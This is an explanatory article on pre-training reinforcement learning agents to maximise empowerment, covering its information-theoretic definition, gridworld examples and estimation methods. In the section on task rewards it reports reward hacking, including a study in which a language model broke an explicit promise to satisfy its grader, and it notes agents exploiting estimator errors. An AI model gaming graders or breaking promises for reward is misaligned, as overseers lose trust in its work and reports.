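# Pre-training agents to maximise empowerment before any reward is given

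## What is empowerment, and what does it mean to pre-train an agent on it?

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much control an agent has over what it will later observe. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two outcomes, and can tell them apart afterwards, has one bit of empowerment, while an agent whose actions make no difference to anything it senses has zero. Pre-training an agent on empowerment means training it to get into situations where its empowerment is high, before it has any task. Later training on a particular task starts from what the agent has already learned.

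The proposal belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. It uses mathematics from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 as a theory of communication.

### Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning problem consists of an agent and an environment. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$, for instance the position of a robot in a maze. The agent picks an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. The rule by which the agent picks is its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. It assigns a probability to every action in every state, and in practice it is usually a neural network. After each step the agent receives a reward, which is a single number, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that the rewards add up to more. Schneider, Krug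 and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, the paper that makes the pre-training proposal most directly, write the quantity to maximise in the standard way:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward for reaching a state, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away is worth about 37% of an immediate one. The states, actions, transition probabilities, reward and discount factor together form a Markov decision process.

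The reward is the agent's only information about what its designers want, so somebody has to supply it. Defining it, by hand or from human feedback, is called reward specification. This is easy for the maze, where the agent gets one point at the exit and nothing elsewhere, but much harder for most things people want from a machine. An intrinsic reward avoids this work because the agent computes it from its own interaction with the environment, without reference to any task. Empowerment can serve as such a reward.

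### Mutual information and channel capacity

Information theory starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a random variable $X$ it is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a coin with heads on both sides has none. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

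$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

The second term is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. If a friend tosses a coin and reports the result over a clear telephone line, the toss and the report share 1 bit of mutual information, but they share 0 bits if the line carries only static.

A channel is anything that takes an input $x$ and produces an output $y$ with some probability $p(y \mid x)$. How much information gets through depends on the channel, but also on how the sender uses it. Someone who says "heads" every time, whatever the coin did, conveys nothing even over a perfect line. To get a number that describes the line alone, one takes the best case over all possible ways of choosing the input. That number is the channel capacity:

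$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

### Empowerment as the capacity of a channel

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, then at the University of Hertfordshire, applied this to agents. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, treat the world as a noisy telephone line that runs from the agent back to itself. The agent's actions are the transmitted signal and its later sensor reading is the received one. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel. For a single step from state $s$,

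$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

and for $n$ steps,

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1, \dots, a_n)} I(A_1, \dots, A_n; S_n \mid s)$$

where $S_n$ is what the agent senses after the $n$th action. The number $n$ is the horizon. In this original version the agent fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance and does not look at the world again until the end, which engineers call open-loop control.

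The motive was biological at first. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), lists some quantities that different creatures benefit from increasing: the sugar concentration around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group, the money in a person's bank account. In their view, having more of any of these means having more options. They also cite the board game Othello, where players made a breakthrough in strategy once they began to value "mobility", the number of moves open to them. Empowerment generalises mobility, and its inventors summarise it as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

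Empowerment is measured with information theory rather than by counting available moves, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results. The measure includes only influence that the agent can perceive. The companion paper illustrates this with a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never senses the effect, directly or indirectly, that control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

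Because the formula takes the maximum over every possible way of choosing actions, empowerment doesn't depend on what the agent actually does. It is a property of the state, given the agent's body and the rules of its world. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, suggest imagining the agent without its controller and studying the "empty shell" that is left.

### A worked example on a grid

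The formula simplifies in a deterministic world, where each action sequence has exactly one outcome. Knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, so $H(S \mid A) = 0$ and the mutual information equals $H(S)$, the entropy of the outcome. Entropy is greatest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, and the agent can always make them so by spreading its choices evenly over them. Empowerment then reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in their survey, *Empowerment*.

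An agent on a square grid might have five actions: a move in each of the four directions, and waiting. If it tries to walk into a wall, it stays where it is. From an open cell it can reach five cells in one step, counting its own, so its one-step empowerment is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. In a corner, two of the moves have the same effect as waiting, which leaves three outcomes and an empowerment of $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. In a dead end, with walls on three sides, the agent can only leave or stay, which gives $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. If it were completely walled in, its empowerment would be zero, because all five actions would have the same result. Klyubin and colleagues mapped one-step empowerment over a maze of ten by ten cells and found values from 1 to 2.32 bits, as this arithmetic predicts.

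The same calculation works for longer horizons. Two steps allow 25 action sequences, but many of them end in the same place (moving left then right, for example, has the same result as waiting twice). On an open grid they lead to only 13 cells, so the empowerment is 3.70 bits. The agent can reach $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells in $n$ steps.

A second experiment in the same paper adds a box to the grid without adding a term for boxes to the empowerment formula. In an empty grid, five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. An immovable box lowers it slightly in nearby cells, to as little as 5.86 bits, because the box blocks some paths. A pushable box raises it nearby, to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent controls the box's position as well as its own, but only if the agent can see the box. If the agent's sensor registers only its own position, empowerment around the pushable box is a uniform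 5.93 bits again.

Anything beyond the horizon has no effect on empowerment, so an agent with a one-step horizon gets no signal from a pushable box three cells away. But if the horizon is so long that the agent can get nearly anywhere from nearly anywhere, all states score about the same. Schneider and colleagues found a mostly uniform map at 32 steps in their gridworld. To address this, they propose discounted empowerment, which adds up the values for many horizons and gives the longer ones less weight.

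So far the agent's actions have always worked. Suppose instead that it has two actions, left and right, with one outcome for each, and that each action has the wrong effect 10% of the time. Textbooks know this as the binary symmetric channel; MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, introduces it as a disk drive that now and then flips a bit. Because the two actions are mirror images, the best the agent can do is use them equally often, and the uncertainty about the outcome is then 1 bit. Knowing the action removes most of that uncertainty but not all of it. What remains is

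$$-0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

and the agent's empowerment is therefore $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. An error rate of one in ten has cost it nearly half its control, which may seem a lot, but an observer who sees the outcome has no way of telling which tenth of the cases went wrong. At an error rate of 50% the actions make no difference and empowerment is zero. At 100% it is back to a full bit, since an agent whose controls are reliably reversed can simply press the other button.

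At every error rate strictly between 0 and 100%, the agent can reach the same two states. Once there is noise, the number of reachable states is therefore a poor guide to empowerment, which depends on whether the agent can reach those states on purpose. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, estimated empowerment across a maze with teleporters and found that it collapsed at the teleporter entrances, where the agent's next position is random.

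### Having control and using it

Everything above concerns what an agent could do, which the literature has not always distinguished from how much influence its actual behaviour has. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls the first potential empowerment and the second effective empowerment, and illustrates the difference with a hiker on a mountain. A hiker who stays at the summit, with every trail down still available, is in control, while a hiker who sets off down one of the trails is exercising control. The paper credits the distinction to Philippe Capdepuy's 2011 doctoral thesis, which used the word "actualized" for the second kind. Below, "empowerment" without a qualifier means potential empowerment.

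The formal definitions need one more idea, the skill. A skill is one behaviour out of a learned set, and the agent selects it by feeding a code $z$ to its policy, which becomes $\pi(a \mid s, z)$. Unlike a fixed sequence of actions, a skill can react to what happens on the way. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the code and a future state:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s) = I^{\pi}(Z; S_+ \mid S_0 = s)$$

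The code $Z$ is equally likely to be any of the skills, and $S_+$ is a state picked at random from the agent's future, with the near future more likely than the distant future. Four skills that lead the hiker down four separate trails would score close to the maximum of 2 bits, because anyone who meets the hiker later can work out which skill was running. If all four followed the same path, they would score zero. Potential empowerment is the highest effective empowerment that any set of skills could achieve from that state, so no particular set can exceed it. Garg and colleagues therefore train skills to maximise effective empowerment and use the result as an estimate of potential empowerment.

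The phrase "a policy that maximises empowerment" is ambiguous in a related way. It may refer to the distribution over actions that attains the maximum in the definition at a given state, which is the capacity-achieving policy. Or it may refer to a policy that takes potential empowerment as its reward and heads for states with more of it. That is the empowerment-seeking policy (Schneider and colleagues call it "capacity-maximizing"), and Ji and colleagues define it as

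$$\pi_{\text{pot}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \mathcal{E}(s_t)\right]$$

The capacity-achieving and empowerment-seeking policies behave differently in the grid's dead end. Four of the five actions there (three blocked moves and waiting) leave the agent where it is, and only one takes it out. If the agent chose uniformly at random, it would leave a fifth of the time, and its actions would convey only 0.72 bits. The capacity-achieving policy raises this to the full 1 bit by having the agent leave half the time, regardless of whether the other cell has higher empowerment. Under the empowerment-seeking policy, the agent leaves at once, because every other kind of cell has higher empowerment, and keeps moving until it reaches the cell with the most options within its horizon.

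An agent that reaches the most empowered state in its world stays there, because its reward depends only on where it is. Its effective empowerment is then zero, because its behaviour is entirely predictable and so conveys no information. Salge and colleagues also separate potential from actual influence, noting that an empowerment-driven agent calculates how it could affect the world, but that this calculation does not itself bring about any of those effects.

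An agent could also gain empowerment by acquiring better sensors or limbs, which Klyubin and colleagues studied in simulated evolution. In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent's body is fixed, so it can only gain empowerment by moving to states where empowerment is higher.

### From pre-training to fine-tuning

The pre-training proposal uses the empowerment-seeking policy as a starting point for learning other things. The procedure below follows Schneider and colleagues' version, with the gathering of experience made explicit.

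1. The agent interacts with its environment without any reward, and records which states follow which actions. In a small gridworld whose rules the designer already knows, the rules can stand in for these records.
2. An algorithm computes the empowerment of each state for some chosen horizon.
3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy with that number as the reward, $R(s) = \mathcal{E}(s)$.
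4. The designer reveals the reward for a task. The states, the actions and the way the world responds to them all stay the same.
5. Training continues on the new reward, and it starts from the pre-trained policy instead of a randomly initialised one. This is fine-tuning.

A task given after pre-training is called a downstream task. In the gridworld experiments, it is to reach a particular goal cell. The idea is that an agent that already knows how to get out of dead ends and into the open should need fewer attempts to learn the way to the goal than one that begins by moving at random.

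Many other methods share this outline and differ only in the signal they use during the first phase. The general approach is called unsupervised reinforcement learning. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026), which pre-trains agents on a different principle, defines it as giving the agent $M$ steps in the environment with no reward function, then $N$ steps to solve whatever task comes up, with $N$ much smaller than $M$. The long phase happens once and serves all the tasks that follow.

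The agent can carry several policies from pre-training into the reward phase. Skill-learning algorithms change the third step to train a set of behaviours for high effective empowerment, whereas Schneider and colleagues train one policy for high potential empowerment. Once the reward is given, the agent can try out its skills and keep the one that gets the most reward, which is how Ji and colleagues model adaptation to a new task.

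Garg and colleagues train a network to estimate the empowerment of any state, using recordings of earlier behaviour collected by an unknown policy with no rewards attached. They then freeze the network and discard the skills they trained along the way. A separate agent learns the downstream task, using the frozen estimate to guide its exploration. It receives a bonus for actions on a path through a highly empowered state, whether that state comes before or after the action. They considered rewarding the agent for empowerment directly, as in the third step above, but decided against it because the agent might then stay in a highly empowered state even when the task lies elsewhere.

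## Why train an agent for control before giving it a task?

The case for pre-training on empowerment has three premises. First, task rewards take a lot of work to write, are often too sparse to learn from, and have flaws that agents can exploit. Second, language and image models acquired general abilities from unlabelled data, but reinforcement learning has no settled equivalent. Third, control over the environment is useful for so many tasks that an agent can learn it before anyone knows which task it will get.

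### The trouble with task rewards

After learning from text, language models practise on tasks such as fixing a bug or filling in a spreadsheet. Each task comes with a grader, usually a program, that scores the attempt, and the score serves as the reward. Companies that train these models now buy such tasks in bulk. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this trade for the research organisation Epoch AI, heard that a typical task costs $200 to $2,000. The simulated software for the task costs extra, and one interviewee put the price of a faithful copy of a workplace program like Slack at around $300,000.

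A reward that someone has paid for can still teach an agent nothing if every attempt fails, because the training algorithms compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. An agent that moves at random has the same problem in a maze where the only reward is one point at the exit, because every walk scores zero until one happens to reach the exit.

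The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may find the fix in a later version of the code left in the folder. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on rewards makes a model aim to satisfy the grader itself. They made two copies of a partly trained language model and trained each further on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

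In a late version of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training, the copy that had learned the grader rewards completion broke its promise 87% of the time, while the other copy did so 9% of the time. In an earlier version from the same training run, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training on rewards continued.

Empowerment helps most when rewards are sparse, because every state has an empowerment value and the agent gets a signal at each step instead of waiting for a lucky success. It saves less work, since somebody must still write a reward for fine-tuning, although a pre-trained agent might need fewer attempts to learn from it. It doesn't stop the agent from gaming the fine-tuning reward, and the agent can game an estimate of empowerment too. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, found that one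 version of their estimator gave a simulated ant high scores for tiny movements that a neural network had learned to tell apart, though the ant was doing nothing of interest.

### Learning without labels

A language model needs no grader during pre-training because it learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, and the label is simply the next token in the text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reinforcement learning comes afterwards, in fine-tuning and in training for multi-step reasoning. Computer vision has a similar method for learning from unlabelled images. Schneider and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning lacks one, and that video would be a natural source of data because there is so much of it. But video contains no rewards, so an agent that learns from it needs another objective, and they list empowerment among the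 candidates.

Zighem and Vie (2026) address the same gap differently in *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing*. They generate random Markov decision processes with random rewards, solve each one exactly, and train a network to recover the solution from limited exploration. On a five-by-five grid not seen in training, the network typically needed 6 episodes to find the best policy, whereas Q-learning, a standard algorithm, needed 1,205. The training worlds had a few dozen states at most, and the approach has not yet been shown to work in larger ones.

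*PriorZero* (2026) lists other candidates for pre-training agents: learned models of how an environment behaves, visual features extracted from pixels, and prediction of unlabelled video. Without a standard recipe, robotics developers have largely borrowed pre-training methods from language and vision. According to *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), systems such as RT-2 and Gemini Robotics combine images and text from the web with labelled recordings of robots handling objects.

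The gap therefore exists for agents that learn from their own interaction with a world, but developers have found ways around it, and it gives no particular reason to prefer empowerment to the alternatives. The comparison with text is also weak, because a model has to learn about an enormous range of subjects to predict text well. An empowerment-seeking policy has to learn how to reach the states with the most options, and it may not learn much else.

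### Control as preparation

The main argument for empowerment is that control is worth having whatever comes next. Salge and colleagues open their survey by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would rather own one, even with no bottle to open, and they wouldn't decide this by simulating the rest of their lives with and without it. They would also rather be rich than poor, healthy than sick, and free than imprisoned. According to the survey, these preferences have preparedness in common.

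Preparedness stands in for something that the agent cannot calculate, namely its future success. Pain works in a similar way. An animal that touches fire does not estimate the effect of burns on its chances of survival, but it pulls away because it hurts, and on average that keeps it alive. Empowerment is an attempt to put a number on preparedness, and Salge and colleagues claim three advantages for it:

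- It is local. The agent can compute it from the way its own surroundings respond to its actions, without knowing the whole world.
- It is universal. The same formula applies to any body and any environment that one can describe with probabilities, so an agent that gains a sensor or loses a leg can go on using it.
- It is task-independent. The formula contains no goal, although the user still has to set a few parameters, such as the horizon.

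Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, compare intrinsic motivation to unsupervised learning and ordinary reinforcement learning to supervised learning. Most intrinsic motivations reward an agent for what it has just learned or experienced. Empowerment instead identifies which states are good to be in, and it can do so even when there is nothing new to learn.

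For a long time, the evidence that agents maximising empowerment do anything generally useful came from small worlds. *Scaling Empowered Agents* extends it to Crafter, a Minecraft-style survival game with 22 achievements, such as collecting materials and making tools. Without any task reward, the agents reached 7 or 8 achievements per game after a billion training steps, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that explored without rewards. They gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make other tools. They also dodged and killed zombies, because an agent loses all control when it dies. Agents rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to craft.

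Many tasks in the game would require these sorts of things, which supports the premise. The support is indirect, however, because the experiment counted what the agents did unprompted and did not then give them a task.

### Three hypotheses

Salge and colleagues sort the claims made for empowerment into three hypotheses. The behavioural hypothesis is that evolution has produced organisms which, when they have no specific goal, behave as if they were maximising their empowerment. The reasoning resembles the argument about sparse rewards. Natural selection gives too little feedback to shape a separate response to every situation, so a general-purpose drive would be valuable. The hypothesis can be true even if organisms don't compute empowerment, as long as they behave much as if they were maximising it. One could test it by checking whether people prefer states with high empowerment.

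The evolutionary hypothesis is that the adaptation of an organism's body tends to increase its empowerment. A sensor that detects only things the organism cannot affect, or a limb whose effects it cannot perceive, uses energy without adding control, so selection should remove it. One could test this hypothesis by evolving simulated creatures for a purpose other than empowerment and checking whether their empowerment rises.

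The AI hypothesis, the one relevant to pre-training, holds that empowerment gives an artificial agent a task-independent motivation that produces behaviour useful for a range of goals. As evidence, Salge and colleagues could cite agents that balanced poles and found the centres of mazes. But they wrote that work on empowerment had not yet provided a conclusive argument for any of the three hypotheses, and they left open when maximising empowerment would help with a task specified later. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues have since proved a version of the AI hypothesis for worlds with discrete states, under conditions on the tasks, and shown that it can fail in continuous worlds.

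### A starting point or a replacement for reward?

People who find the AI hypothesis plausible can draw a weak or a strong conclusion from it. The weak conclusion is that empowerment gives an agent a good starting point, but the agent still needs a reward to learn its task. The strong conclusion is that empowerment can replace reward as the agent's objective.

Schneider and colleagues make the weak claim and test it in gridworld experiments. Meta-learning also aims to give an agent a good starting point, by training it on many sample tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. Someone has to supply those tasks, whereas pre-training for empowerment needs none.

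*Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022) describes an agent with a simulated body that dies if the agent fails to look after it. The agent receives no reward signal. It chooses the goals that will increase its empowerment the most, so it avoids death, which would end its control over everything.

Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, develop the mathematics. They object that a reward compresses everything about an outcome into one number, which cannot tell the agent what will happen or why it matters. In place of the reward they use two functions. One, $f_g(s,a)$, is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ achieves the goal, and the other, $f_c(s,a)$, is the probability that it violates no constraint. The agent then maximises its chance of ever reaching the goal without a violation:

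$$\kappa(s) = \max_a \left[ f_g f_c + (1 - f_g) f_c \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, \kappa(s') \right]$$

The first term is the chance of succeeding now. The second is the chance that the agent has neither succeeded nor broken a constraint, multiplied by its chance of succeeding from the next state. The method also records when and where each policy is likely to end, which lets the agent chain policies into long plans.

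The agent uses empowerment to decide which goals are worth pursuing. It picks the plan with the largest expected gain in empowerment, which Ringstrom and Schrater call valence. The value of a key, for instance, is the agent's empowerment with the key minus its empowerment without it. If the agent looks only three moves ahead, the key has value only near the door. If it considers sequences of whole policies, such as "go to the door", the key is valuable across the entire map. In a talk summarised in Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 6* (2025), Ringstrom applies the same idea to people, explaining that someone who loses a passport abroad panics because they can suddenly no longer travel, attend events or go home.

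This approach does not break completely with reward. An ordinary reward-maximising agent would maximise the same $\kappa$ if it got one point for reaching the goal, with no discounting, and the episode ended there or at the first constraint violation. Somebody also has to provide the goals, the constraints and a model of the world. In the paper's running example, a honey badger must take honey and flowers to a friend without dying of thirst. Empowerment can explain why the badger should want water and the key to a mountain pass, but Ringstrom and Schrater assign it the delivery. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a forum essay that derives human drives for power, knowledge and status from empowerment, concedes that empowerment cannot be an organism's only value, because organisms would then never mate.

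### Tasks that general control does not help with

The weak claim has exceptions too. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent which maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal state with low empowerment. Suppose an agent is pre-trained in a corridor of nine cells, where it can step left, step right or wait, and the horizon is four steps. From the middle cell it can reach all nine cells, which gives 3.17 bits, but from either end it can reach only five, or 2.32 bits. If it maximises empowerment, it therefore walks to the middle and stays there.

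If the task is then to reach a cell chosen at random, the middle is the best place to wait, because the goal is 2.2 steps away on average, compared with 4 steps from an end. But preparing equally for every task is a good plan only if the tasks are spread out. If every goal is at the left-hand end, the agent waits four steps away and has learned to walk away from the goal. It has to unlearn that habit during fine-tuning before it can learn anything else.

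Other tasks require the agent to use up its options. A corkscrew is worth owning because it can open a bottle, but opening the bottle is irreversible, and an agent that only maximises its options has no reason to open it unless doing so gives it more options. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues used one policy to accumulate empowerment and a separate set of skills to use it up.

Learning to control one thing may also not help an agent with another. The same researchers put their simulated ant in an arena with a ball. When they measured empowerment over all 42 variables, including the ant's joints and the ball's position, the ant went to the middle of the arena and stayed there, because it could be empowered without touching the ball. When they measured empowerment over only the ball's position, the ant went to the ball and learned to kick it in different directions. Only the second ant learned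 skills that would help it play football, and this depended on the designers' choice of which variables to count.

An agent can control its surroundings but know very little about the rest of the world. Salge and colleagues note that empowerment identifies good states once the agent knows how its environment responds to its actions, but unlike curiosity, it does not drive the agent to explore. If the task lies somewhere the agent has never been, pre-training may have taught it nothing about how to get there.

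## How is empowerment computed, and why is it hard?

In a deterministic gridworld, computing empowerment only requires counting the cells that the agent can reach. When actions sometimes fail, counting no longer works, and one has to find the way of choosing actions that makes the outcome most informative about the actions taken. An exact algorithm for this has existed since 1972, but it is too slow for anything much larger than a maze. Researchers have therefore mostly worked on approximations, and an agent trained on an approximation can learn to exploit the approximation's errors.

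### The exact method

Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published the algorithm in 1972. It gives every action a weight, which is the probability of choosing that action, and improves the weights in rounds. Salge and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Start with equal weights. (Other starting weights also work, as long as none of them is zero.)
2. Score each action by how distinctive its outcomes are, using the formula below. Here $p(s')$ is how often the outcome $s'$ occurs overall under the current weights.
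3. Multiply each weight by $2^{d(a)}$, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the mutual information, which is the weighted average of the scores, stops rising.

$$d(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a) \log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid a)}{p(s')}$$

Suppose an agent has three actions. The first two both lead to state X, and the third leads to state Y. With equal weights the agent ends up in X two thirds of the time, so its outcomes are lopsided and carry less than one bit. The first round goes like this:

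| | Action 1 (to X) | Action 2 (to X) | Action 3 (to Y) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.918 bits |
| Score $d(a)$ | 0.585 | 0.585 | 1.585 | |
| Weight times $2^{d(a)}$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | |
| New weight | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 bit |

After one round, X and Y are equally likely and the agent has reached the capacity of 1 bit. All three scores are equal, so further rounds change nothing. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) shows that one round from equal weights is enough in any deterministic world, because the round divides each action's weight by the number of actions that end in the same place.

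The algorithm needs more rounds when actions have random outcomes. For example, an agent might be able to wait, which always leaves it where it is, or step forward, which succeeds half the time. Choosing the two actions equally often gives 0.311 bits of mutual information. The first round lowers the probability of stepping from 50% to 46%, the second lowers it to 44%, and later rounds move it towards 40%, where the mutual information reaches the capacity of 0.322 bits. The best probability of stepping is below 50% because stepping is the less reliable action.

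Each round is simple arithmetic, but the number of weights grows exponentially with the horizon, because every sequence of moves counts as a separate action. With five moves available at each step, there are 3,125 sequences at a horizon of five steps, nearly 10 million at ten, and 95 trillion at twenty. The algorithm also needs the probability of every outcome of every sequence, and it has to run again for each state. According to Mohamed and Rezende, the total computation is on the order of $N^K S^2$ for $N$ moves, a horizon of $K$ steps and $S$ states.

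The number of states also grows very quickly. A room of 100 cells has 100 states if it contains only the agent, about 10,000 if it also contains a pushable box, and about a million with two boxes. If the agent sees its world as a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels, there are $2^{400}$ possible images, or roughly $10^{120}$.

One early shortcut keeps only the few action sequences that contribute most to empowerment at each stage, then extends each by a few more steps. Salge and colleagues report that this makes longer horizons feasible, although the result is no longer the true capacity.

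### Why continuous worlds need noise

A robot's joint angles and motor forces vary continuously, which creates a problem that faster computing can't fix. If an agent could set its position to any real number and read it back, both with perfect accuracy, its empowerment would be infinite because it could store unlimited information in the decimal places.

Simulations often have no noise, so nearly every sequence of actions has a slightly different result. In every state, empowerment then equals the logarithm of the number of possible sequences, which makes it useless for deciding where the agent should go. Noise prevents this in real machines, but in simulations the designer has to add it. The amount they add determines how large a difference between two outcomes must be before it counts.

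An alternative is to divide the continuous world into bins and apply the exact algorithm, but the binning can distort the result. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and the designer rounds its position to the nearest whole number. At 1.5 the agent seems to have control, because a step down changes the rounded number and a step up does not. At 1.0 it seems to have none, because neither step changes the rounded number. The line is the same everywhere, so the difference comes entirely from the rounding.

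### Guessing the action from the outcome

The approach that made larger environments feasible trains a neural network to infer which action caused an outcome, rather than to predict outcomes from actions. If the network can infer the action accurately, the agent must have had control over the outcome.

The derivation starts from the fact that mutual information is symmetric. One can write it as the uncertainty about the action before seeing the outcome, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

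$$I(A; S' \mid s) = H(A \mid s) - H(A \mid S', s)$$

The first term is easy, since the agent chooses the actions itself. The second depends on $p(a \mid s', s)$, the true probability that action $a$ was the cause of outcome $s'$, and nobody can compute this in a large world. In 2003 David Barber and Felix Agakov proposed replacing it with a guess, $q(a \mid s', s)$. On average a guess can never do better than the true probabilities:

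$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(a \mid s', s)] - \mathbb{E}[\log q(a \mid s', s)] = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)\big] \geq 0$$

The quantity on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Substituting $q$ for $p$ therefore gives a number that cannot exceed the true mutual information:

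$$I(A; S' \mid s) \geq H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(a \mid s', s)]$$

This is a variational lower bound, and the network that supplies $q$ is called the decoder. Training the decoder to predict more accurately raises the bound without changing the true value.

In the three-action example, the bound depends heavily on the decoder. With weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the uncertainty about the action is 1.5 bits. A perfect decoder assigns probability 1 to action 3 when the outcome is Y, and 1/2 each to actions 1 and 2 when the outcome is X, which gives a bound of 1 bit. If the decoder instead assigns 90% to action 1 and 10% to action 2 when the outcome is X, the bound drops to 0.63 bits. An untrained decoder that always assigns 1/3 to each action gives −0.08 bits, which is a correct but uninformative lower bound.

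The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is the same procedure with a perfect decoder. It alternates between finding the best guesses for the current weights and finding the best weights for those guesses. The newer methods replace both steps with neural networks that learn from samples.

### The estimators of 2015 to 2020

Mohamed and Rezende, at Google DeepMind, were the first to do this for empowerment on a larger scale. Their agent acts in the world and records where it started, what it did and where it ended up. The decoder learns from these records to predict the action sequence, one move at a time. A second network, the source, learns which sequences to try, favouring those that the decoder can identify. A third output learns to predict the resulting empowerment from the state, so that the agent can estimate it with little computation. The agent then takes whichever action leads to the highest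 predicted empowerment.

The method needs no model of the world's dynamics because it averages only over observed experience. Its computation grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially. In a two-room gridworld, the estimates correlated almost perfectly with the exact values, even though the networks received only pixels. The agents also coped with worlds too large for the exact method. One laid bricks to hold back flowing lava, and another rolled away from a predator in a physics simulation. But all of these experiments used a horizon of only five steps, and the agent still had to commit to the whole action sequence in advance.

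*Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017) used the same bound for continuous control. It assumed a differentiable model of the dynamics, which can be used to calculate how a slight change in a motor force would change the next state. Where no model exists, Karl and colleagues learn one from recorded sensor readings and motor commands. The model lets the training algorithm improve the source and the decoder together. Without a model, Mohamed and Rezende had to restrict how random the source could become, because otherwise it would only have grown more random.

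They then train a separate policy to reach empowered states. At each state on a simulated path, the source selects one action, the model computes the result, and the decoder's success at identifying the action becomes the policy's reward. The finished policy runs fast enough to control a machine in real time, but any mistake in the model carries over into the estimate of control used to train the policy.

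Other researchers avoided the decoder by assuming a simple kind of channel. If actions have a roughly linear effect on the later state, and the noise follows a bell curve, then the world resembles a radio link with several antennas, and engineers already know the capacity of such a link. One can split it into independent channels, where channel $i$ has strength $g_i$ relative to the noise. With a limit $P$ on the total power of the actions, the capacity is

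$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{\sum_i P_i \leq P} \; \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 (1 + g_i P_i)$$

The best way to divide the power is called water-filling. All the power goes to the strongest channel at first, and once the returns there have diminished enough, the next strongest begins to get a share. This is very fast to compute, but the power limit can change which states have the most empowerment. For example, at a power of 0.2, a state with one channel of strength 4 has more empowerment than a state with two channels of strength 2 (0.42 bits against 0.26). At a power of 10, it has less (2.68 bits against 3.46).

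Salge and colleagues saw the same kind of reversal with a simulated pendulum. With a weak motor, the pendulum swung up and balanced, because gravity amplifies small pushes at the top. With a strong enough motor, it could stay hanging at the bottom, because it could reach everywhere from there.

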